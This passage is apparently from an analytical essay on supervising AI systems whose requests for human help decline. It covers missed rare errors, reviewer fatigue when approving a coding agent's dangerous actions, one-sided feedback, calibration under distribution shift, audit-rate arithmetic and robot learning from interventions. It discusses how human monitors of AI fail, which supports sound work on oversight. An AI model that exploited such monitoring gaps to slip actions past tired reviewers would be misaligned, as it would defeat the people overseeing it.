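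Extremely rare targets are even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic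 were found by all six, so at least those seven were visible.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, which may have made them readier to call a case suspicious. They raised more false alarms there (27% against 20%), although that difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues could hardly have avoided the mismatch, since radiologists would notice if half the patients in their clinic had cancer.

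These results matter for random audits. When the invoice firm audits 475 high-scoring invoices, about five (1%) contain errors, a rate similar to that among the mammograms. Clerks who missed 30% of those errors would find three or four, and the firm would estimate its error rate at about 0.7%. With the same miss rate, an audit of 300 decisions that found no errors would support an upper limit of about 1.4% on the error rate, instead of 1%. As Dai suggested for a related reason, the firm could hide the system's answer. Clerks would then code every invoice from scratch instead of looking for rare mistakes, which would probably prevent most of the undercounting.

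The effect should be weaker when the system asks for help, because it asks about low-scoring answers, which are often wrong. If a calibrated system asks about invoices that score 0.70, three in ten of its proposed answers need correcting. The danger returns when nearly every request should be approved, as with coding agents whose users approve almost everything.

### Nineteen endoscopists

A study of colonoscopy offers some evidence that people get worse at a task after a machine has been helping them with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without the software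 in roughly the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, so they can't rule out that busier doctors hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also suspects that the two groups of patients differed in ways the adjustment missed. The two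 centres with the highest starting rates had the largest drops, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

With the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before they had the software, though the difference could be chance. This is also puzzling, because such software has raised detection by about eight percentage points in randomised trials. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or something else lowered the rate, such as healthier patients or quicker examinations.

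Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues say that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time, an argument they use to dismiss other effects of time. A change in attention seems more plausible than a loss of skill, and they suggest that doctors who come to rely on the software may be less motivated and less focused without it. The study doesn't test what happens when people handle fewer cases, because the doctors still did every examination themselves and did more of them than before.

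### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to step in if the car made a mistake. The crash investigators' report, quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, said the car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that the operator spent 34% of the trip glancing at a phone and last looked at it about six seconds before the crash. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* gives the investigators' estimate that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and avoid her.

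The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. Green's *Death By Uber 4* argues that this misplaces the blame, because a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the same route 72 times without trouble. "Inevitable" seems too strong, since Uber had forbidden operators to use phones while driving. But the company had also made the rule easier to break. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber originally put two operators in each car and encouraged them to report colleagues who broke safety rules, but cut the number to one per car in October 2017. Uber's policy called for random checks of camera footage, but the company could not show the NTSB when, or whether, anyone had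 checked for phone use.

One crash can't show how often safety drivers stop watching. The timing also fits Bainbridge's account only loosely. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the crash happened about 19 minutes into the drive, well within the half hour that people can supposedly stay attentive. Boredom from many identical trips is a more likely explanation than fatigue from this one.

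The crash is better evidence for the point about running knowledge. Someone who looks up from a phone can't work out in two to four seconds what a driver who had been following the road would already know. Bainbridge's advice for failures that develop within seconds was to build a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that wasn't possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

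### Too many requests

People can also make worse decisions when a system asks too often, so a falling request rate may improve supervision. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who has to stop the dangerous actions of a coding agent. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with every request, until it reaches 20%. In symbols,

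r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of requests so far. If C is 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, many chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan labeled 83 of them risky enough to need a person's approval or to be blocked. A language model gave each action a risk score, and Turan varied the score above which an action went to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was too tired to stop it.

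| Requests before the reviewer starts to tire | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan stresses that this is a modelling result. Sending everything to the reviewer is worse because of the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan did not fit the curve to data from real people. The reviewer in the model also never recovers, so adding breaks would change the numbers.

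The model leaves out the loss of practice. In it, a reviewer performs best before the first request, whereas in Bainbridge's account an operator performs worst after a long time without one. If both are right, supervision first improves as requests become rarer, because people's attention is spared, and later worsens because they are out of practice. Neither Bainbridge nor Turan has measured the point at which it starts to worsen.

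### When wrong answers become training data

A reviewer's mistake affects one case if the system doesn't learn, but it also affects similar cases later if the system trains on the reviewer's answers. Mistaken labels had this effect on the Road Runner Blocker.

Suppose the firm sends its clerks 1,000 invoices that each score 0.93, along with the system's proposed codes, 70 of which are wrong. Tired clerks correct 49 of these and approve the other 21, so the records list 951 of the system's codes as correct. After retraining, the system scores such invoices at about 0.951, just above the threshold of 0.95, and stops asking about them. Its accuracy is still 93%, so the request rate has fallen only because the system has become more confident. Checking its calibration against the clerks' answers would not reveal the problem.

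The firm doesn't lose money by ending these reviews, because each one cost $5 and prevented errors that would have cost $4.90 on average. But a rested clerk who caught all 70 errors would have saved $7 per invoice, so the reviews would have been worth keeping. The firm can't discover this from its records, because the 21 missed errors appear there as correct codes.

Asking several tired clerks about each invoice may not help much. If their mistakes were independent, a second clerk would catch many of the first one's, but the low-prevalence effect makes every clerk more likely to find nothing wrong. Laboratory studies disagree about whether having two people search reduces the effect.

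### Keeping people in practice

A firm can keep its supervisors in practice by pooling requests from many machines. If 100 robots each ask for help once every ten hours, one person who serves them all gets ten requests an hour. Bainbridge similarly noted that operators in plants with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in their normal work. But the person still knows nothing about a robot's situation until it asks for help. Many requests may also arrive at once, as can happen with robotaxis. Nor does pooling make confident errors any more common among the cases people see, and screening radiologists still missed the planted cancers despite reading a great many mammograms.

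Planting known test cases is the remedy with the best experimental support. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 32 students searched for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, and showed the students afterwards where it was. The share of ordinary targets that students found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no reliable increase in false alarms. The planted displays made up a quarter of the total, so a workplace that copied the design would add a lot of extra checking.

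The benefit also depended on planting the right kind of target. In another of the experiments, with 160 students, those who saw only one kind of planted target got no better at finding the other. Planted invoices with the wrong building code would therefore probably not help clerks notice a wrong vendor, and people cannot plant kinds of mistakes they haven't anticipated.

Test cases can also measure how much people miss. Many countries require airports to add fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Evans and colleagues proposed a similar check for radiologists. If clerks catch 70% of the errors the invoice firm plants, the firm can divide the error rate from its audits by 0.7 to get a better estimate, provided planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often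 to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Airports tell screeners who spot a fake weapon that it was a test, so they can avoid this loss of trust.

For manual skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators can teach general strategies, but they can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about. But the Polish doctors in the colonoscopy study already worked without the software on some days, and they did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations unaided. If their decline was real, regular unaided practice did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that there is still no established way to prevent such a loss of skill. At the invoice firm, having clerks code ordinary invoices from scratch during audits would at least give them practice while measuring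 the system's errors.

A lower request rate also leaves more time for each case, which was part of the appeal of Christiano's scheme. The clerks who used to handle 2,000 invoices could spend four times as long on each of the remaining 500, unless the firm employs fewer clerks as requests fall. Bainbridge agrees that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Extra time lets them catch up on the situation before they decide.

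Extra time seems to do less for finding rare errors. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including one that forced them to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. A study of 60 people by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, suggests a possible reason. If people miss rare targets mainly because their minds have wandered, more time won't necessarily bring their attention back.

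## Can the system discover mistakes it is confident about?

Even an attentive clerk can correct only the invoices that the system sends, so the system learns only from those. This is called one-sided feedback. For example, the contractor's bills used to score 0.70 because the contractor worked on two buildings. After a few corrections the bills score 0.96, and no clerk looks at them again. If the contractor then moves from one building to the other, the system keeps charging the first, and the score stays at 0.96 because the training data has not changed.

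People discover some mistakes anyway. A vendor who doesn't get paid will complain, so somebody will probably correct a wrong vendor code within weeks. But a repair charged to the wrong ledger account may bother nobody and stay in the books for years.

### Two months with the same records

In the healthy version of the invoice example, training moved 1,500 invoices a month above the threshold, and the system got 1% of them wrong. In an unhealthy version, it gets 8% of them wrong and everything else stays the same.

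| | Before training | After training, healthy | After training, unhealthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices sent to clerks | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors in the 8,000 the system already handled | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Errors in the 1,500 newly released | 0 | 15 | 120 |
| Cost of reviews | $10,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Cost of errors | $8,000 | $9,500 | $20,000 |
| Total cost | $18,000 | $12,000 | $22,500 |

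The firm is now $4,500 a month worse off than before training. Its managers see requests fall from 2,000 to 500 and spending on reviews fall by $7,500, as in the healthy month. All 120 new errors are in invoices that no clerk sees. The two months can produce the same 500 reviewed invoices and the same scores on the other 9,500, so no calculation on those records can distinguish them. Chow's shortcut also fails, because if the 1,500 invoices have an average score of 0.99, it estimates 15 errors among them in both months.

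The reviewed invoices give some indirect evidence about errors in the unreviewed ones. Clerks still see invoices that score just under 0.95, and if a fifth of those scored 0.94 are wrong, the firm should also distrust those scored 0.96. But this inference assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with the score, and it won't reveal the problem if one vendor's bills all score 0.99 and all go to the wrong building.

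### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) gave the problem a mathematical form. A learner sorts apples and can find out whether an apple is rotten only if it tastes it. If it throws an apple away, it never learns whether the apple was good. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives two practical cases. A spam filter rarely learns that it has blocked a good email, because people often don't check what it blocks. If a court keeps someone in custody because a program predicts they will commit another crime, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

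For the invoice system, tasting means sending an invoice to a clerk. The system can waste a review on an invoice it had coded correctly, or it can let a wrong one through. Suppose it codes one vendor's bills wrongly and all the others correctly, and nobody knows which vendor that is. If the firm later learned the right code for every invoice, the system would make one mistake and then know which vendor to ask about. With one-sided feedback, a system that releases everything will be wrong every time that vendor sends a bill.

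It can do better by sending a clerk some of the invoices that it would otherwise release, chosen at random. If there are T invoices and each has a chance p of review, the firm wastes about pT reviews and lets through about 1/p errors before a clerk catches one. The sum

pT + 1/p

is smallest when p = 1/√T, and it then comes to 2√T. For 10,000 invoices, that means reviewing 1% of them, with about 100 wasted reviews and up to about 100 errors. Full feedback would have kept the total to one mistake.

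Helmbold and colleagues' general limit on the expected number of mistakes is M₊ + 2√(T × M₋), where M₊ and M₋ are the most wasted reviews and missed errors that a learner with full feedback would make. Raman and colleagues prove that no method can fundamentally improve on this for the single bad vendor. If the supply of possible vendors is unlimited, the number of mistakes in the worst case must grow in proportion to √T. (With a fixed list of vendors, the system could check each of them once and be done.)

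The formula counts both kinds of mistake equally. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, the firm should instead minimise 5pT + 100/p, which gives a review rate of about 4.5% for 10,000 invoices. That is a worst-case figure for one hidden fault that a single correction can fix, but the method is one of the few ways to derive an audit rate instead of guessing one.

*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order of the cases, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview first. For some problems, the number of mistakes then stays constant or grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. Choosing the order doesn't help much with the bad vendor. If 100 vendors send 100 invoices each, the system must either check an invoice from most of the vendors or risk getting all 100 invoices from one vendor wrong. That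 is still around 100 checks or mistakes, the square root of the 10,000 invoices.

### Selective labels

Researchers who study courts and hospitals met the same difficulty when they tried to test programs against human decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge grants bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) calls such outcomes selectively labelled and proposes a method called contraction to work around the missing ones.

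Contraction uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a strict one releases 80, and both get similar cases. Court records show which of the lenient judge's 90 returned to court. A program ranks those 90 by risk and drops the ten riskiest, leaving 80. If fewer of them failed to return than of the strict judge's 80, the program has chosen better than the strict judge. The invoice firm could borrow the idea by leaving one office on the old model, so that clerks there still code the kinds of invoice that the other offices release.

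This problem affects AI evaluation well beyond courts. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for testing a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions that an exact evaluation must meet. The recorded facts must account for which cases have known outcomes, and every kind of case must have some chance of having a known outcome. Judges can break the first condition by reacting to something the file doesn't mention, such as a defendant's manner. The invoice system meets the first condition because the score alone decides which invoices a clerk sees. But it breaks the second, because an invoice that scores 0.96 has no chance of review unless the system adds random audits.

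Statistical corrections can't do the same job. The usual correction for an unrepresentative sample gives more weight to underrepresented kinds of case, which doesn't help if the sample has none of them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels even when the data record every relevant factor. They propose filling in some missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. That seems reasonable where the experts are good, but it would also copy any mistake they all make.

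### Training on its own answers

One-sided feedback leaves a mistake in place. A system that also trains on its own answers can make the mistake worse, because each wrong code it enters becomes another example of how to code such invoices.

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier on a small number of labelled pictures and on its own guesses for the rest. The network learned its wrong guesses along with the right ones, which made it more confident in the wrong ones and harder to correct, a problem the researchers call confirmation bias. With 4,000 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, this method had an error rate of 11.40%. Training on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions, lowers a network's confidence, and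 it cut the error rate to 7.16%.

Blending wasn't enough with only 500 labelled pictures, and the error rate was 32.10%. Each training batch of 100 contained about one picture with a human label, so the network learned mostly from its own predictions. Arazo and colleagues responded by guaranteeing a minimum number of human labels in every batch.

As the invoice firm's system asks for less help, a larger share of its training data also comes from its own output. If the firm trains it on all invoices, clerks supply 20 of every 100 codes before the improvement and 5 of every 100 afterwards. The firm can avoid reinforcing the system's errors by training it only on codes that clerks have entered or checked. The contractor's bills would still go to the wrong building, but the system would not become more confident in that error each month.

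Language models can also train on their own answers, with more mixed results. In one method, the model answers each question many times and gets a reward for agreeing with its most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

A model's accuracy can rise as it becomes overconfident. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each, and for each question the model gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. The more frequent answer is right for 70 of the questions. Before training, the model answers 54% correctly (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30). After training, it always gives the answer that was more frequent, so it answers 70% correctly. If it asks for help whenever its confidence is below 0.95, it asks about all 100 questions before training and none afterwards,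 even though it is now certain of 30 wrong answers.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that majority-vote training roughly doubled performance on held-out mathematics tests at its peak, but that performance could collapse if training went on too long. A small set of questions with checked answers was enough to show when to stop. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found similar collapses with several rewards based on the model's own certainty. One such reward stayed stable but brought little improvement. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more favourable to majority votes and tries to explain when they can replace checked answers, but it still describes the question of when such training works as unsettled.

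### Why high scores mislead when conditions change

A threshold on confidence would still limit confident errors if the scores stayed calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) recounts the 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that the neural networks of the time were systematically overconfident. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises the 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration gets worse under distribution shift, even where a model keeps some of its accuracy. It also cites later work by Guillory and colleagues, who found that confidence-based estimates of accuracy, which include Chow's shortcut, become less reliable under natural shifts.

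The standard correction is temperature scaling. A network's raw output for a question with two answers is a number t, which it turns into a confidence score with

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Temperature scaling divides t by a constant T before this step. The developer chooses T so that scores match accuracy on a set of cases with known answers. If T is 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875. The system gives the same answer as before but now asks for help with it.

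*When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) uses the same function to show how a shift affects this correction. In its mathematical model of networks that work on linked data, a case with confidence σ(t) has accuracy σ(κt). When κ is 1, the network is calibrated. If a shift halves κ, cases scored 0.98 are right only 87.5% of the time, because odds of 49 to 1 have become odds of 7 to 1. Setting T to 1/κ, which is 2 here, would correct the scores. But finding κ requires knowing the right answers in the new conditions, and one-sided feedback doesn't provide them.

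Hekler and colleagues tested six image models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that on familiar pictures the three older ones were overconfident and the three newer ones underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was right 86.2% of the time, and its confidence was off by an average of 9.4 percentage points, mostly because it was too low. Shifts in the data raised confidence relative to accuracy in every model, which made the older models more overconfident and partly offset the newer models' underconfidence. On a newly collected set of similar photographs, the calibration error of the newer models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points and that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1.

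Correcting the newer models can therefore increase their calibration error on unfamiliar pictures. On familiar pictures, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's error from 9.4 points to 1.6. But for EVA, another of the newer models, it made the error 1.8 points worse than no correction under heavy image corruption and 3.4 points worse under the heaviest. The correction had removed underconfidence that would have kept the error lower on those images. A firm that recalibrates its system on last month's invoices takes the same risk, because later invoices may differ.

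Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, looked for methods that keep models better calibrated when the data changes. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, from reading mammograms to identifying wildlife, and tested them under real changes such as a new scanner or a different location. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several models helped further. Recent methods designed for such shifts did not necessarily beat simpler ones, and improving calibration under shifts often worsened it on familiar cases.

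These results suggest that a developer can reduce confident errors considerably, but they don't show how a system could find the ones that remain. Averaging several models can still leave such errors, because models trained on the same clerks' corrections may all send the contractor's bills to the same wrong building.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes another training method and reports lower calibration error than most competing methods at every level of image corruption. The method may well be an improvement, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings on artificially corrupted images don't always carry over to natural changes.

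Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that a change in the mix of cases does not necessarily spoil calibration. It would do so for the earlier batch of invoices scored 0.90. The system was right on 97.5% of the utility bills and 60% of the legal bills, which averaged 90% because there were four times as many utility bills. If the firm starts to receive equal numbers of each, accuracy at that score falls to about 79%. Had the system been right on 90% of each kind, no change in the mix would have affected the average.

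### How much auditing is enough

The direct remedy is to have clerks check some invoices that the system was confident about. They could check 1% of the 9,500 that it doesn't send them. A more targeted option is to check 10% of the 1,500 that it has just stopped sending.

| Audit | Invoices checked per month | Cost | Errors expected in a healthy month | Errors expected in an unhealthy month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
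| 1% of all invoices not sent to clerks | 95 | $475 | about 1 | about 2 |
| 10% of newly released invoices | 150 | $750 | 1.5 | 12 |

One month of the first audit isn't enough to distinguish a healthy system from an unhealthy one. The audit would find two or more errors in about a quarter of healthy months, and one or none in about 40% of unhealthy ones. After a year, the firm would expect about 11 errors from a healthy system and 24 from an unhealthy one. An alarm set at 17 errors would then go off falsely in about 7% of healthy years and miss about 6% of unhealthy ones. By that time, an unhealthy system would have cost the firm $54,000 more than it paid before training.

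The second audit needs only a month. An alarm set at five errors would go off in about 2% of healthy months and fail to go off in fewer than 1% of unhealthy ones. It would still work fairly well if clerks missed 30% of the errors, as the radiologists did with the planted cancers. Clerks would find about eight errors in an unhealthy month instead of 12, and the alarm would miss about 8% of unhealthy months. In an unhealthy month the audit pays for itself, since catching 12 errors saves $1,200.

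To run this audit, the firm has to identify the newly released invoices. It can keep the old model running in the background and list the invoices that the old model would have sent for review but the new one doesn't. Leaving one office in ten on the old model would also produce about 150 of these invoices. Neither method would reveal that the system had got worse on the 8,000 invoices it already handled alone, for instance because a large vendor had changed its billing. The firm therefore needs to audit a small sample of those too. If it checks 1% of them and 10% of the newly released ones, it can estimate total errors by counting each error in the 1% sample as 100 and each error in the 10% sample as 10.

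A month without any errors is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n random audits all come out clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The last step works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 150 clean audits of newly released invoices, the limit is 2%, well below the 5% at which releasing them stops being worthwhile. For 95 clean audits of all the unsent invoices, the limit is about 3.2%, which still allows 300 errors a month.

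Under this rule, a very small audit can miss many errors even if it finds none. Christiano's coin flip sends about 0.001% of decisions to a person, or 10,000 out of a billion. If none of those 10,000 reveals an error, the error rate is probably below 0.03%, but that still allows up to 300,000 bad decisions in the billion. Handling more decisions doesn't lower that limit, because at a fixed audit rate f, a clean record is always compatible with up to about 3/f errors in total. The limit is about 300 errors for a 1% audit and about 30 for a 10% audit.

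### Searching for blind spots

Random audits mostly check correct answers. *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (Matheson, 2019) describes how researchers at MIT and Microsoft tried to predict where the confident errors would be. In their example, a self-driving car learned to drive in a simulation without ambulances. On a real road, it doesn't distinguish an ambulance from any other big white vehicle, so it doesn't pull over for the siren.

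First, a person watches the trained system act and signals when it makes a mistake or is about to. According to eeNews Europe's *MIT Microsoft model identifies AI blind spots*, the researchers then combine this feedback with the original training data to train a second model that predicts where the system needs more information.

Counting good and bad actions would often miss the problem. Suppose the car cannot tell ambulances from other big white vehicles, and 95 of every 100 vehicles in that group are ordinary vans. If it treats them all as vans, it does the right thing 95% of the time. A confidence score of 0.95 would be calibrated, but the car would still get every ambulance wrong. TechHQ's *Model developed to stop autonomous AI mistakes* reports that the researchers instead used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a statistical method for estimating the truth from labels that disagree. Mixed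 feedback on situations that look identical to the car is then a clue that it is missing something.

The approach is promising because it looks for errors that the confidence score can't reveal. But it requires a person to watch the system even when it is confident, which is the work that fewer requests for help are supposed to save. A firm could perhaps use it for short periods, after each retraining or when conditions change, and then focus its audits on the situations that the second model flags. The evidence at the time was thin, because the researchers had tested the method only in a video game simulation, according to Smart Cities Dive.

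### A legal duty to control feedback loops

The EU's AI Act will require some developers to deal with part of this problem. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs will shape later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats these loops as a cause of distribution shift, since a model's outputs can change the data it later receives.

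The clause does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, observed that the proposed amendment changed when these duties apply but not what they require.

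The clause fits a system that trains on its own answers, but it fits one-sided feedback less well. A developer who trains only on human corrections has arguably stopped the system's outputs from feeding back into its inputs, yet errors above the threshold can persist for as long as nobody checks them. The same article also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, which could cover such errors. But it sets no audit rate or limit on error, so much will depend on the standards, most of which were still in development in October 2026.

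### What would settle the question

The best test would use a long series of cases that people have already answered. A statistical agency that coded everything by hand before it automated may have such a file. Researchers could run two copies of the same system through the cases in order. One copy would get the human answer only when it asked. The other would get the same number of answers, but a tenth of them would be for cases picked at random from those it was confident enough not to ask about. Partway through, the researchers would change something that the confidence scores don't reflect, such as which building a contractor works on.

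They would then use the recorded answers to compare how many errors each copy made on the cases it had recently stopped sending to people. If the first copy corrected its confident errors about as fast as the second, one-sided feedback would be a minor problem in practice, and people could place more trust in a falling request rate. If both asked for less help but only the second made fewer mistakes, the improvement would come from the random checks. CARE's tests came close to this comparison, but the researchers did not test CARE against a version that also audited confident cases.

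For a system already in use, the deciding figure is the error rate among newly released cases, measured by people who code a random sample of them without seeing the system's answers. If the operator reports that figure alongside the request rate every month, through at least one real change in the work, outsiders can tell the $12,000 month from the $22,500 month.

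## Do robots that learn from interventions come to need fewer?

Checking a robot's unaided work is often easier than checking an invoice code, because anyone can see whether a shirt is folded. Researchers have tested many robots that learn from human corrections, and several recent models clearly improved at their tasks. There is less evidence that they also needed less help over time, because researchers often fixed the amount of help in advance or left it to a supervisor's judgement.

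### Why a correction can be worth more than a demonstration

A robot that copies demonstrations learns what to do in the situations its teacher got into. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the teacher never showed it, where it is likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast such mistakes can add up. Suppose the robot errs with probability ε at each step while it stays in familiar situations, and the task has T steps. It can expect about εT first mistakes, and in the worst case each one spoils the rest of the task, which is up to T steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as

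εT × T = T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a robot can make up to 10 mistakes in a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. A task twice as long can have four times as many mistakes.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the robot trains on the demonstrations.
2. The robot tries the task and records the situations it gets into.
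3. The teacher gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The robot adds the answers to all its earlier data, retrains and tries again.

After enough rounds, at least one version of the robot has an expected cost of at most

the teacher's cost + u × T × ε′ + a constant.

Here ε′ is the error rate of the best possible copy of the teacher on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If ε′ is 0.1% and u is 2, the middle term is 0.2 for a 100-step task and only doubles when the task doubles in length.

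This works only if the teacher can recover from the robot's mistakes. If the robot drops a glass, nobody can undo the mistake, so u may be as large as T and the growth is quadratic again. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to uT. ε′ may be larger than ε, because the robot's mistakes can lead to harder situations than the ones its teacher showed it.

Experiments support the basic idea. *DreamVLA* (2026) compares two ways of training a simulated humanoid robot on 800 successful runs. One version used only ordinary demonstrations. The other used 200 ordinary demonstrations, then three rounds of 200 runs that showed how to recover from the robot's own errors. The version trained with recovery runs had success rates of 54%, 60%, 69% and 18% on four tasks, against 0%, 54%, 57% and 0% for the version trained without them. Increasing the ordinary demonstrations from 200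 to 800 changed none of the four rates by more than three percentage points.

The robot maker AgiBot found a similar difference with real robots. In *SOP* (2026), another 80 hours of demonstrations raised a model's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of robots working with human corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are clock time, so if four robots worked at once, as in the study's largest test of fleet size, they supplied 12 hours of experience, still far less than 80.

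### Who decides when a person steps in

DAgger's teacher has to label every situation without controlling the robot. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that this can be unsafe, and that people give worse labels when the machine doesn't seem to respond to them. In their version, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever it seems necessary. This method did better than DAgger at simulated and real driving.

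The person then has to watch all the time, and the intervention rate depends on who is watching. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for clear signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped. One experienced participant stepped in because the robot was navigating inefficiently.

A learner can also treat the absence of an intervention as information. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) used both interventions and their absence to teach a car to avoid collisions with about one minute of human control. This saves a lot of human effort, but the learner would also count a supervisor's lapse of attention as approval.

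Other designs let the robot decide when to ask. SafeDAgger predicts how much the robot's action will differ from the supervisor's and asks for help when the difference is large. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the robot's policy, the program that picks its actions, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that a situation is unfamiliar. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) argues that neither signal is enough. Even a small difference can ruin a grasp, though a large one hardly matters while the arm is moving through empty air. The robot may also need help in a situation that is familiar but difficult.

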